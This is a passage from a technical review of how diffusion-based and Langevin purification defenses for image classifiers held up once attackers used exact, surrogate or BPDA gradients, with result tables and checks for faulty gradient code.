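The same default setting can undermine an attack on a Langevin purifier. If the software treats the gradient inside each step as a constant, the Jacobian of every step is the identity. The evaluator would then have run BPDA while thinking they had computed the exact gradient through 1,500 steps.

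### Judging a rival's code

Kassis and colleagues have an interest in the outcome because their toolkit competes with the attacks they criticise. Their evidence also varies in strength. For DiffHammer, they describe what the code does, which anyone can check in the published files. For MimicDiffusion, a new attack broke the defense, so the original claim is wrong regardless of how the first evaluation was done.

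Kassis and colleagues have a less direct case against *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), by Yiming Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues say they computed the exact gradient by checkpointing, and reported 62.11% robust accuracy for DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues got 48.05% with DiffGrad and take the difference as confirmation of errors in the other group's backpropagation, though they don't identify a particular error. They averaged 128 noise draws per gradient, so the number of draws could explain part of the difference. Their second comparison is more convincing. They repeated Liu and colleagues' stricter test, which purifies the finished image 20 times, and robust accuracy fell from 56.25% to 30.86%, even though they used 20 attack rounds and only 10 draws per gradient.

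An attack with a correct gradient can still be weak if it uses too few rounds or noise draws. *ADBM* criticises an earlier checkpointed attack on DiffPure for this, not for computing the wrong gradient. The claim that every earlier implementation had problems also doesn't mean that every earlier result was far off. Kang and colleagues' checkpointed attack had left DiffPure at 46.88%, slightly lower than DiffGrad's 48.05%, although DiffGrad's figure came from only 10 attack rounds. The problems in the older code can't have done much harm in that case.

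### Checks that catch these faults

The most direct check is to compare the checkpointed gradient with plain backpropagation on a chain short enough to fit in memory. Kassis and colleagues describe the drift in the time steps as negligible on short paths, however, so a five-step test could pass even if the gradient through the full defense is wrong. On CIFAR-10, an evaluator may not need to shorten the chain. Each step's graph takes 0.3 GB or less, so DiffPure's 100 steps should need at most about 30 GB, which fits on a 40 GB GPU.

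Plain backpropagation can't reveal a missing second derivative, because it makes the same omission and the two wrong gradients agree. Finite differences can. The evaluator picks a direction v, moves the image a small distance δ both ways along it, and compares

(L(a + δv) − L(a − δv)) / (2δ)

with g · v. This takes two forward runs and no step graphs, so it works on a chain of any length. For the toy defense that squares 3 three times, δ = 0.001 gives 17,496.014, and the true derivative is 17,496. A much smaller δ makes the result worse, because the two losses become so close that rounding swamps their difference. In the one-pixel version of MimicDiffusion, finite differences give 0.7 where the faulty software reports zero.

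Checking every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image separately would take 6,144 forward runs, but a few random directions are enough. For each direction v, the check compares the gradient's dot product with v to a finite-difference estimate of the slope along v. If the entries of v are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, the typical gap between the two is the length of the gradient's error vector, so a relative error near 100% would show up almost immediately.

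Both forward runs must use the same noise. If the loss differs by 0.1 between two noise draws and δ is 0.001, the noise alone adds 50 to the estimate.

Replaying the noise also lets Kassis and colleagues run their check, which compares rerun states with saved ones. They say this check covers the guidance gradients too, once the code includes them. However, it can't show whether the code includes them, because treating the guidance as a constant changes a step's derivative but not its output.

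| Fault | Plain backpropagation, full chain | Finite differences | Comparing rerun states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps drift | finds it | finds it | finds it |
| Convolution method changes | finds it | error too small to see | finds it |
| Large backward steps from small-step states | finds it | finds it | finds it |
| Guidance treated as a constant | misses it | finds it | misses it |
| Direct route from the image left out | finds it if second derivatives are on | finds it | misses it |

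Comparing the finished attack with BPDA can help reveal a wrong gradient without access to the gradient code. An attack that uses an exact gradient should normally be much stronger than BPDA, so one that can't beat BPDA is suspect. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 81.45% robust accuracy under BPDA but only 46.84% when they differentiated the purifier through their surrogate.

Beating BPDA by a modest margin is weak evidence that a full gradient is correct. Wang and colleagues' full-gradient attack beat their own BPDA attack on both DiffPure and GDMP, so comparing the two would have missed the fault that Kassis and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues also report one case where the full gradient did worse than BPDA, against a purifier that cleans each image with five steps of optimization. On ten easy ImageNet classes, BPDA left 22.66% worst-case robustness and the full gradient left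 45.31%. The cause may be a coding error, or a correct gradient that is too noisy or too small to follow. A finite-difference test on a few images would help to tell them apart.

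## Which claims for diffusion purification fell under exact gradients?

Most rechecks of diffusion purification start from the 70.64% robust accuracy that Nie and colleagues reported for DiffPure in 2022. They attacked 512 CIFAR-10 images using adjoint gradients, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The classifier was a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network common in robustness papers, and with DiffPure it labelled 89.02% of unattacked images correctly. Kang and colleagues put the best defenses without diffusion at about 65% robust accuracy in the same setting, so DiffPure appeared to be the strongest defense.

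Attacks that avoided the purifier's derivative were weaker than the adjoint attack, which made the adjoint attack's 70.64% look like a cautious estimate of robustness. Kang and colleagues tried two black-box attacks, SPSA and Square Attack, and each left about 83% of the images correctly classified. BPDA left 78%. An attack that averaged the classifier's gradient with the output of the denoising network came closest to the adjoint attack, at 73%.

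### From 70% to about 46%

Lee and Kim's surrogate attack overturned the claim in 2023 by reducing DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84%. Citing the same work, Kassis and colleagues list 48.28% for the WideResNet-28-10, and *ADBM* lists 51.13%. The *ADBM* figure is probably for the larger WideResNet-70-16, because the paper also quotes 71.29% for the adjoint attack, which Kang and colleagues list for that network. All three surrogate figures are about 20 points or more below the accuracy under the adjoint attack.

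Huanran Chen and co-authors seem to have run the first checkpointed attack on DiffPure, in a paper posted in May 2023, although Kang and colleagues claim to have been first. The attack left DiffPure with 53.52% robust accuracy. This is higher than under the surrogate attack, which is odd because the checkpointed attack has a better gradient. *ADBM* attributes the result to too few attack rounds or too few noise draws. Its own attack used 200 rounds with 20 draws each, run three times on 512 images, and got 45.83%. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the rounds gave 46.16%, so neither noticeably strengthened the attack.

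*ADBM* quoted the 53.52% instead of rerunning the earlier attack, so its experiment doesn't show that rounds and draws caused the whole difference. The paper also promoted its own defense, a purifier trained to remove adversarial noise, and DiffPure was the main competitor. But it attacked both defenses with the same method, and other groups have since reached nearly the same figure for DiffPure.

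The exception is the 62.11% that Yiming Liu and colleagues reported, which Kassis and colleagues contested, reporting 48.05% instead. The table compares the exact-gradient evaluations whose full settings are known. Kassis and colleagues, like Du and colleagues, purified each finished attack image once. APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, adjusts its step size as it runs.

| Evaluation | Classifier | Images | Rounds | Draws per gradient | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
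|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ADBM* | probably WideResNet-70-16 | 512, three runs | 200 | 20 | 90.49% | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 256 | 10 | 128 | 89.46% | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues, APGD | WideResNet-28-10 | 510 | 100 | 20 | 89.00% | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues, PGD | WideResNet-28-10 | 510 | 100 | 20 | 88.82% | 43.53% |

The results lie within five points of each other even though the groups used different images and settings. Chance could explain a gap that size, since a robust accuracy near 48% has a standard error of about three points with 256 images and about two with 510. Liu and colleagues' 62.11% is too far from the other results for chance to explain, so their attack was probably weaker.

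Kassis and colleagues came close to the others' results with 10 rounds instead of 100 or 200. They averaged the gradient over 128 draws per round, which made it steadier. In total they differentiated the purifier 1,280 times per image, compared with 2,000 for Du and colleagues and 4,000 for the *ADBM* team.

### Was DiffAttack exact?

DiffAttack, published by Kang and colleagues in 2023, left DiffPure at 46.88%, close to the results in the table. Whether its result belongs there depends on whether the attack used exact gradients, and later papers disagree about that. Kassis and colleagues list it among the methods that compute the full gradient by checkpointing, but add that it kept using the adjoint method against DiffPure. Du and colleagues cite it in their main text as exact backpropagation through checkpointing, but in an appendix they deny that it is exact, and in a table they label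 its result a surrogate attack.

The name refers to a method for computing gradients, an extra loss term, and the code the group ran on each type of purifier. These have to be judged separately.

DiffAttack's method for computing gradients is exact because it is checkpointing with every state saved. The formula that Kang and colleagues give applies the chain rule step by step, although Du and colleagues object that the method avoids doing so. The code that Du and colleagues reproduce as evidence handles the noise jump at the start of the purifier, and it computes that jump's exact derivative.

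The extra term changes what the attack tries to maximize. The total loss is

L = L_class + λ · L_dev

where L_class is the ordinary classification loss, λ is a weight, and L_dev is the term that rewards drift in the intermediate states. An attacker can compute the gradient of this sum exactly, but it is not the gradient of the classification loss, and following it may not be the best way to change the label.

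Kang et al. apparently didn't use their own recomputation method against DiffPure. Kassis et al. and Du et al. both report that DiffAttack uses adjoint gradients there. This fits Kang et al.'s reason for introducing recomputation, which is that the adjoint method doesn't apply to purifiers that run in discrete steps. The 46.88% is therefore best read as the result of adjoint gradients plus an extra loss, and only DiffAttack's results against discrete purifiers count as checkpointed.

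Adjoint gradients did surprisingly well here, since the same method had left robust accuracy at 70.64% for Nie and colleagues. DiffAttack's extra loss may have helped, because it acts directly on intermediate states. DiffAttack also keeps perturbing an image after the first misclassification, so that the image will be misclassified more reliably under fresh noise.

The size of the test set may matter too. Kang and colleagues report nine robust accuracies for DiffAttack against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and all nine are whole multiples of 1/64. This would be very unlikely with 512 images and suggests that they attacked 64, in which case the standard error would be about six points. Du and colleagues reran DiffAttack on their own 510 images and purified each finished adversarial image once. They got a robust accuracy of 55.49%, ten points higher than under their exact-gradient attack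 on the same images. DiffAttack was probably weaker against DiffPure than Kang and colleagues reported.

### Does the extra loss help?

Kang and colleagues designed the loss to counter vanishing gradients. They proved a bound that links the drift of the states to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the data distribution, so if an attack makes the states drift far enough, that estimate must be poor somewhere. The theorem doesn't show that these errors change the classifier's decision, since a badly reconstructed cat can still be classified as a cat.

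Kassis and colleagues rebuilt DiffAttack with their own exact gradients and compared it with an ordinary AutoAttack run using the same gradients. The clearest result was on ImageNet with DeiT-S, a transformer classifier. They attacked 256 images for up to 100 rounds with 16 draws per gradient, and the defense took the majority label of eight purifications. DiffAttack left 42.21% of the images correctly classified and the ordinary attack left 32.81%, a difference of 24 images. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks tied against DiffPure, and DiffAttack was ahead by 2.35 points, or six images, against GDMP.

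The extra loss can weaken the attack because the attack follows only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose the classification loss has a gradient of −0.2 for some colour value, so the attack should lower that value, but the weighted extra loss has a gradient of 0.3. The sum is positive, so the attack raises the value and the classifier becomes more confident in the right label. Kang and colleagues warn that too large a weight λ can confuse the attack's direction.

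The comparison also shows that vanishing gradients were not why DiffPure had looked robust. If the classification gradient vanished over a hundred denoising steps, an attack that relied on it alone should have done badly. But this attack did at least as well as DiffAttack against DiffPure on both datasets.

### Adjoint, BPDA, surrogate and exact gradients side by side

Apart from Lee and Kim's test on the ten-step variant of DiffPure, most comparisons between gradients set one group's new result beside another group's old one. Du and colleagues ran all four types of gradient themselves against DiffPure with the WideResNet-28-10, using PGD with 20 draws per gradient. They tested each attacked image both by purifying it once and by averaging the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications. The clean accuracies in the table are for 50 purifications.

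| Gradient | Images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, one purification | Robust accuracy, 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 100 stated, 60 more likely | 93.33% | 88.33% | 91.67% |
| BPDA | 510 | 93.72% | 80.39% | 86.08% |
| Surrogate | 510 | 87.06% | 50.39% | 50.59% |
| Exact | 510 | 93.33% | 43.53% | 41.76% |

APGD with exact gradients left 42.75% accuracy in the last column. Averaging over 50 purifications makes predictions more stable, which helps the defense on images it usually gets right and hurts it on images it usually gets wrong. Accuracy therefore rises from one column to the next under weak attacks and falls under the exact attack.

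The adjoint row needs the most caution. Du and colleagues state that they used 100 images, but no whole number out of 100 gives 88.33% or 91.67%. The accuracies do match counts out of 60, with 56 correct on clean images, 53 after the attack with one purification and 55 with 50. If so, the adjoint attack reduced the number of correct images by only one when it averaged over 50 purifications. Sixty images are few, but 55 correct out of 60 is compatible with a true robust accuracy between roughly 82% and 97%, so chance can't explain the gap from the exact result.

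To measure how much their results vary, Du and colleagues separately ran the exact attack three times on a set of 60 images. With 50 purifications they got between 55% and 58%, about 15 points more than on their 510 images. If the adjoint row comes from a similarly easy set, the true gap between the two gradients is closer to 35 points than 50.

The adjoint attack was also much weaker when Du and colleagues ran it than when Nie and colleagues used it to lower DiffPure's robust accuracy to 70.64%. Du and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from the attack's settings or from how each group decided that an image was broken. The drop from the original 70.64% to about 46% is therefore a safer measure of the better gradient's effect than the 50-point gap in the table.

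The surrogate row has a different problem. It probably describes an attack on a shorter, less accurate purifier, and it can't show how well a surrogate attack carries over to the full one. Clean accuracy with one purification was only 80.00%, compared with 88.82% in the exact row. Du and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate's larger denoising steps, which implies that they used the shortened purifier to test the images as well as to attack them. Lee and Kim, by contrast, test on the real defense. When the *ADBM* team cut DiffPure's noisy sampler from 100 steps to 10, clean accuracy similarly fell from 90.49% to 84.77%.

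Of the three approximations, BPDA has the most reliable results. Du and colleagues got 80.39% with one purification, the *ADBM* team 81.40% and Lee and Kim 81.45%. These figures are within about a point of each other, which suggests that BPDA is easy to run correctly and leaves little doubt that it is a weak attack on DiffPure.

The paper is a preprint with several errors. The text gives 42.75% for PGD and 41.76% for APGD, but the tables have them the other way round. One table lists a clean accuracy of 100% in a row taken from DiffAttack, where Kang and colleagues reported 87.50%. These errors don't change the main finding, because accuracy under the exact attack is about 42% either way, but they make the smaller differences in the paper hard to rely on.

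### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues claimed about 41% to 44% robust accuracy for DiffPure, depending on the classifier. The Du group attacked 100 images for 50 rounds with 20 draws per gradient. Kang and colleagues also tested DiffAttack against the same classifiers.

| Classifier | Clean, Nie and colleagues | Robust, adjoint | Robust, DiffAttack | Clean, Du and colleagues | Robust, exact |
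|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 28.13% | 77% | 22% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 31.25% | 81% | 34% |
| DeiT-S | 73.63% | 43.18% | 32.81% | not tested | not tested |

Du and colleagues' figures are for 50 purifications. With one purification, the exact-gradient attack left 24% and 33%, so the number of purifications doesn't explain the fall.

Their clean accuracies are nine to ten points higher than those of Nie and colleagues. Their images were probably easier, since the classifiers got 90% of them right without any purifier, while a ResNet-50 normally gets about three-quarters of ImageNet's test images right. Easier images should make a defense look more robust and the exact attack look weaker.

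Comparing each attack with its own starting point accounts for this. For the ResNet-50, the adjoint attack made the defense misclassify 40% of the images it had classified correctly, and the exact attack made it misclassify 71%. For the WideResNet-50-2, the shares were 38% and 58%.

With 100 images, the standard error is between four and five percentage points. The ResNet-50's 19-point fall is well beyond that. The WideResNet-50-2's 10-point fall is only about two standard errors and would be weak evidence alone, though DiffAttack's lower figure for the same classifier also supports a fall.

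### Purifiers whose designers relied on BPDA

GDMP's claimed robustness fell much further than DiffPure's. Jinyi Wang and co-authors introduced this guided purifier in 2022 and tested it with BPDA and with an attack on the classifier alone. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results that Kassis and colleagues collected for the WideResNet-28-10, with each finished image purified once. The last row is their own run, with 10 rounds and 128 draws.

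| Attack on GDMP | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 93.50% | 90.06% |
| BPDA, Lee and Kim's run | 89.96% | 75.59% |
| Surrogate, Lee and Kim | 89.96% | 24.53% |
| Exact, Kassis and colleagues | 93.36% | 19.53% |

Robust accuracy was 51 points below the BPDA figure with the surrogate and another five points lower with the exact gradient. Kassis and colleagues attribute the five points largely to differentiating the guidance. Their figure of 19.53% is 50 of 256 images, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, and Lee and Kim attacked a different sample, so the five-point gap could be partly chance.

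Under the same attack, GDMP kept less than half as much robust accuracy as DiffPure. One likely reason is that it adds less noise, going only 36 noise levels deep in each of its four rounds, compared with 100 for DiffPure. Kang and colleagues varied the noise in the purifiers they attacked and found that small amounts left a defense vulnerable because they made useful gradients easier to compute. GDMP's guidance may also weaken it, since it pulls the purified image back towards the attacked one.

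Tsachi Blau and co-authors proposed a simpler purifier in 2022 that uses the standard DDPM sampler without guidance. They differentiated the full chain only for short purifiers, such as a 14-step one on CIFAR-10, and used BPDA for longer ones. Kang and colleagues attacked a 100-step version paired with the WideResNet-28-10 classifier. Robust accuracy was 75.00% under BPDA and 54.69% under DiffAttack, which here used checkpointed gradients.

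Du and colleagues reported still lower robust accuracy. With PGD and 50 purifications, it was 76.47% under BPDA and 35.48% under the exact gradient. With one purification, the figures were 70.98% and 41.56%. They also reran DiffAttack with one purification, which left 64.70%, while APGD with their own exact gradients left 40.20%. DiffAttack's recomputation is exact for this kind of purifier, so the difference can't come from its gradient method. It may come from DiffAttack's extra loss, the code, or settings that differed between the two pipelines.

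Du and colleagues conclude that the DDPM purifier is less robust than DiffPure, but part of the difference comes from its lower accuracy on clean images. With one purification, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 88.82% on clean images to 43.53% under attack, and the DDPM purifier's fell from 82.55% to 41.56%, so each lost about half of its accuracy. The DDPM purifier lost a clearly larger share than DiffPure only with 50 purifications (61% compared with 55%).

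### Smaller perturbations

The claims fell by less at tighter perturbation limits. When Kang and colleagues halved the CIFAR-10 limit from 8/255 to 4/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy with the WideResNet-28-10 was 82.81% under the adjoint attack and 71.88% under DiffAttack, a drop of 11 points compared with 24 at 8/255.

The standard alternative to limiting the change in each colour value (ℓ∞) is to limit the Euclidean length of the whole change (ℓ2). The usual ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is much stricter than the ℓ∞ limit, under which the length can reach 1.74. Nie and colleagues claimed 78.58% robust accuracy under the ℓ2 limit, using slightly less noise than they used against ℓ∞ attacks. DiffAttack reduced this to 64.06%.

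Du and colleagues' exact attack left 70.00% robust accuracy with one purification and 77.65% with 50, so DiffPure's ℓ2 claim held up almost fully in their tests. They ran 100 denoising steps in all their diffusion experiments, which suggests that they kept DiffPure's higher noise setting, and this may have helped the defense. Their attack may also have been weaker than necessary. The update rule they print is PGD's sign step, which suits the ℓ∞ limit because that limit caps the change to each colour value separately. Under an ℓ2 limit, an attack is stronger if it changes the most important pixels more, so attacks normally scale the gradient without changing its proportions. If Du and colleagues used the printed rule for both limits, the 70.00% is probably too high. DiffPure's ℓ2 claim remains the least settled of the group.

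### How close a good surrogate comes

Most of the large drops in claimed robustness didn't need an exact gradient. In 2023, Lee and Kim had already reduced DiffPure's by more than 20 points and GDMP's by 51, using the surrogate on chains short enough for ordinary backpropagation. Replacing the adjoint method or BPDA with any gradient that follows the purifier reasonably well was enough.

Few evaluators have run both the exact gradient and a good surrogate, so the exact gradient's advantage is harder to measure. The table lists the available comparisons on CIFAR-10.

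| Comparison | Surrogate | Exact | Gap | Who ran the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, Kassis and colleagues, one purification | 48.28% | 48.05% | 0.2 | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure, Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten | 43.75% | 39.45% | 4.3 | Kassis and colleagues |
| GDMP, Kassis and colleagues, one purification | 24.53% | 19.53% | 5.0 | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure, *ADBM* | 51.13% | 45.83% | 5.3 | Lee and Kim |
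| DiffPure, Du and colleagues, one purification | 50.39% | 43.53% | 6.9 | Du and colleagues |
| DiffPure, Du and colleagues, 50 purifications | 50.59% | 41.76% | 8.8 | Du and colleagues |

The exact gradient does better in every comparison, which would be unlikely if there were no real difference. But the rows using Lee and Kim's figures compare results from different images and attack settings, and Du and colleagues' surrogate rows are probably for a shortened defense.

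The majority-vote row is the only one in which a single group ran both attacks on the same defense with the same settings. Kassis and colleagues say it proves the advantage of exact gradients "unequivocally". The gap is 11 images out of 256, from one run of each attack. The same group attributes an 18-image gap between two other attacks to random variation, though that test was noisier. The result is good evidence that exact gradients have a small advantage, but the exact size of that advantage remains uncertain.

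An experiment in *ADBM* may explain why the surrogate does so well. It replaced DiffPure's noisy sampler with DDIM, which adds no fresh noise, varied the number of denoising steps and attacked each version with its own exact gradient.

| Denoising steps | Clean accuracy, DDIM | Robust accuracy, DDIM | Clean accuracy, noisy sampler | Robust accuracy, noisy sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.50% | 41.21% | 90.49% | 45.83% |
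| 10 | 92.18% | 41.02% | 84.77% | 41.02% |
| 5 | 92.38% | 42.16% | 68.75% | 31.25% |
| 1 | 91.80% | 41.41% | 17.58% | not given |

With DDIM, one denoising step protects the classifier as well as a hundred. The long chain raised the computation needed to attack DiffPure to 400,000 denoiser passes per image, but it didn't make the defense more robust. The noisy sampler does need many steps, because with only a few it can't restore the image, and both clean accuracy and robustness collapse.

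The DDIM column also gives some reassurance about checkpointing code. Ordinary backpropagation can handle a one-step purifier, so faults from rerunning steps can't affect it. The 100-step version, which such faults could affect, had almost the same robust accuracy.

With five DDIM steps, raising the starting noise from level 100 to level 150 increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% but cut clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%. Using DiffAttack, Kang and colleagues found that past a moderate amount of noise, the purifier damages so many clean images that robust accuracy falls too.

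If purifiers with 10 and 100 steps behave nearly alike, an attack on the short one should usually work on the long one, as Lee and Kim assumed. The *ADBM* experiment supports this only indirectly, because it tested each attack on the same purifier that supplied the attack's gradients. The assumption also has limits, since Lee and Kim's attack weakened as they made the surrogate coarser.

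## What did exact gradients show about energy-based and other iterative defenses?

Diffusion purifiers like DiffPure lost at least 20 percentage points of their claimed robustness once attackers had better gradients. The Langevin defense in *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) seems to have lost almost 50. The paper claimed 54.90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against BPDA with EOT. Du and colleagues later reported 6.08% under checkpointed gradients, but for a different network, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

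### How 1,500 small steps remove an attack

Each Langevin step moves the image slightly towards lower energy, as computed by the network U, and adds noise of size η = 0.01. Over 1,500 steps, the noise alone would change a typical colour value by 0.01 · √1500, or about 0.39, many times the change the attacker is allowed to make.

If the process ran forever, the result wouldn't depend on the starting image, so it would erase what the image showed along with the attack. The defense has to stop while the image is still recognizable. Hill and colleagues found almost no robustness with 100 steps or fewer, and no further gain beyond about 2,000. They chose 1,500 as a compromise between robustness, clean accuracy and computation. The classifier was an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with no robustness of its own.

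The defense labels an image by averaging the classifier's outputs over 150 purified copies. Hill and colleagues attacked it with BPDA and EOT, which they considered the strongest known attack on defenses of this type. They ran the attack on the full test set with 50 rounds, 15 noise draws per round and five restarts, which took two and a half days on four GPUs. It reduced accuracy from 84.12% on clean images to 54.90%, while an attack on the classifier alone left 78.91%.

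### The 6.08% belongs to a retrained network

The original energy network uses the Leaky ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.05. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at zero. Du and colleagues trained a new network with the same structure but a smooth activation,

s(x) = (1 − a)x + a√(x² + e²) − ae,  with a = 0.49 and e = 0.01

This curve has a slope of 0.02 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and it bends from one to the other within a few hundredths of zero. Mitch Hill co-authored both papers, so the second isn't a rival's attack on his defense.

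The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at the 8/255 limit. Hill and colleagues averaged over 150 purifications and Du and colleagues over 50.

| Energy network | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, Hill and colleagues | BPDA, fixed step size | 84.12% | 54.90% |
| Leaky ReLU, Du and colleagues | BPDA, adaptive step size | 81.12% | 53.50% |
| Smooth | BPDA, adaptive step size | 84.51% | 55.10% |
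| Smooth | BPDA, fixed step size | 84.51% | 49.80% |
| Smooth | Exact gradient, fixed step size | 84.51% | 6.08% |
| Smooth | Exact gradient, adaptive step size | 85.69% | 6.08% |

In their main text, Du and colleagues compare the smooth Langevin defense's 6.08% accuracy under the exact gradient (31 of 510 images) with the original 54.90%. The better comparison is with its 49.80% under BPDA, which comes from the same network, images and step size. BPDA therefore overstated the smooth network's robustness by about 44 points, the same gap that they found for DiffPure with 50 purifications, but DiffPure still classified 42% of the images correctly under the exact gradient.

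The smooth defense did better under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, where its accuracy was 41.76% against the exact gradient and 73.13% against BPDA. If the exact-gradient attack used a sign step, it may have been weaker than necessary, for the same reason as with DiffPure.

### Why the exact gradient can't beat BPDA on the original network

Each Langevin step subtracts (η²/2) · ∇U(x(t)) from the state and adds noise that doesn't depend on it. Its Jacobian is therefore

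J(t) = I − (η²/2) · H(x(t))

where I is the identity table and H is the Hessian of U, the table of its second derivatives. With η = 0.01, the factor η²/2 is only 0.00005, but the effect builds up over 1,500 steps. If U has a constant curvature of 10 in some direction, the chain multiplies a small change in that direction by (1 − 0.0005)^1500, or about 0.47. A curvature of 100 shrinks the change to 0.0005 of its size, and a curvature of −10 roughly doubles it. These factors determine which parts of an attack survive purification.

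With Leaky ReLU, they are all 1. The network combines linear operations with a piecewise linear activation, so U is also piecewise linear. Within each piece, U is w · x + b for some fixed w and b, so its gradient is the constant w and H is zero. The only exceptions are images exactly on a boundary between pieces, which almost never occur. Every J(t) is therefore the identity, and so is the product of all 1,500.

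The exact gradient for the attacked image is therefore g, the classifier's gradient at the purified image. Identity BPDA also uses g, so for a given noise draw the two attacks take the same step in every round, and checkpointing only adds computing time. Du and colleagues say that PGD and BPDA are equivalent for this reason, which is also why they trained a smooth network. Strictly speaking, the original evaluation had already used the exact gradient.

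Du and colleagues give another explanation, that Leaky ReLU multiplies gradients by 0.05 at each negative input, shrinking them as they pass through the layers. This can't be why the smooth network was easier to attack, because the smooth network's slope for negative inputs is even smaller, at 0.02.

The Hessian is zero only if the energy itself is piecewise linear. A purifier that minimizes a squared error by gradient descent has a nonzero Hessian even with Leaky ReLU, because squaring a linear function gives a nonzero second derivative. GDMP's guidance is a distance, normally a squared error. The reconstruction error that Hoang and colleagues minimize in PurSAMERE is probably squared too, and if so, its exact gradient would differ from BPDA's.

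### A correct gradient that points the wrong way

A tiny change to the image passes through the original defense unchanged, but a larger one may not, because it can push some step across a crease, where ∇U jumps to a new value. The exact gradient contains no information about these jumps.

Averaging gradients over random noise doesn't restore the information that rounding removes from them. Suppose a one-pixel purifier adds a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5, rounds the result to the nearest whole number, and subtracts half of that rounded number. An input of 3.2 becomes a number between 2.7 and 3.7, which rounds to 3 in 80% of draws and to 4 in the other 20%. The rounded number averages 3.2, so the average output is 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6. For any input, the average output is half the input, so its derivative is 0.5. But in any single draw, a tiny change to the input leaves the rounded number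 unchanged, so the derivative is 1, and averaging the derivatives over a million draws still gives 1.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) relies on the gradient of an average being equal to the average of the gradients. This holds if each run's output changes continuously with the input, but here the output jumps. With one pixel, the error only affects the gradient's size. With thousands of pixels, some changes persist through the jumps better than others, and the gradient can have the wrong sign for some pixels.

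Hill and colleagues found evidence of this effect when they calculated the Lyapunov exponent of the Langevin process, the average rate at which two nearly identical images move apart. It was slightly above zero at the noise level the defense uses, so small differences grow. If every Jacobian is the identity, infinitely close images stay the same distance apart and the exponent is zero, so the growth they measured must have come from differences large enough to cross creases.

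They counted this as an advantage, arguing that an attacker can't get informative gradients through a chaotic process. Athalye and colleagues would call that an obfuscated gradient. The smooth network also weakens the argument, because if its dynamics are similar, chaos didn't prevent an attack with exact gradients from succeeding on nearly all of the images.

A similar problem had appeared in earlier energy-based defenses. Their designers had backpropagated through the Langevin steps, but Hill and colleagues found that attacking the classifier alone worked as well or much better. They suspected that the second derivatives were obfuscating the gradient.

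### Is the original claim wrong?

No one has refuted the 54.90% figure. Du and colleagues got almost the same result when they attacked the original network again, and an exact gradient cannot lower it, because BPDA already computes that gradient. But the figure is weak evidence of robustness. BPDA gave similar results for both networks, between 50% and 55%, and attacks using the exact gradient then showed that the other network had almost no robustness. The original network has the same structure and works with the same classifier, so it is probably vulnerable too.

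Running the images that fooled the smooth defense through the original one would be a simple test of the claim. Du and colleagues saved their attacked images but don't report trying this, and no one else seems to have published such a test. If most of the images still fooled the original defense, the claim would be wrong. Otherwise the question would remain open, because attacks often weaken when used on a network they weren't made for.

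The attacker could also keep the original weights and replace Leaky ReLU with the smooth curve only in the backward pass. Setting a to 0.475 would match the original slope of 0.05. This would be BPDA as Athalye and colleagues first used it. It would need checkpointing because the step Jacobians would no longer be the identity. A black-box attack would be another check, since it measures how the output responds to changes big enough to cross creases.

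### Defenses short enough to differentiate all along

In 2021, Jongmin Yoon and co-authors proposed ADP, which adds noise to the image once and then takes at most ten steps. Each step adds a multiple of s(x), the output of a network trained to point towards more likely images. ADP does this for ten noisy copies and averages the classifier's predictions. Yoon and co-authors reported 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack, BPDA with EOT.

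ADP's ten steps fit on an ordinary GPU, so memory was no reason to use BPDA. ADP also avoids the problem of the original Langevin defense, because it gets s(x) from a forward pass. The step's Jacobian therefore contains first derivatives of the network, which don't vanish when the activation is piecewise linear.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, pointed out that BPDA was unnecessary and differentiated the defense directly. Robust accuracy fell to 33.7% on 1,000 images, with 10 attack rounds and 200 noise draws per gradient. A year later, Lee and Kim got 33.48% with 200 rounds and 20 draws, compared with 66.91% in their own BPDA test. Because such different settings gave nearly the same result, a robust accuracy of about a third is believable. That is half of what the designers claimed, but the classifier alone has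 no robust accuracy.

The gradient wasn't enough by itself. When Lee and Kim ran AutoAttack on ADP instead of PGD, 59.53% of the images survived.

DISCO, another purifier that its designers tested with BPDA, uses a learned module to estimate each pixel's original colour before classification. Lee and Kim measured 47.18% robust accuracy under BPDA, about as high as adversarial training, but 0.00% when they differentiated the module.

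Approximate gradients can break defenses of this kind too. Croce and colleagues also tested a defense by Changhao Shi and co-authors that adjusts each image to make the classifier give consistent answers for altered copies of it. Its designers had reported 51.02% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues ran BPDA for 1,000 rounds, averaging the classifier's gradients at all the intermediate images instead of using only the gradient at the final purified image. This pushes the whole path towards a wrong label, and it reduced robust accuracy to 3.7%. Another defense corrects a network's internal activations by gradient descent, and its designers had argued that its gradient was too difficult to calculate. Croce and colleagues rebuilt it and used BPDA to reduce its robust accuracy at a limit of 2/255 from 34.5% to 5.6%.

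### Classifiers built on differential equations

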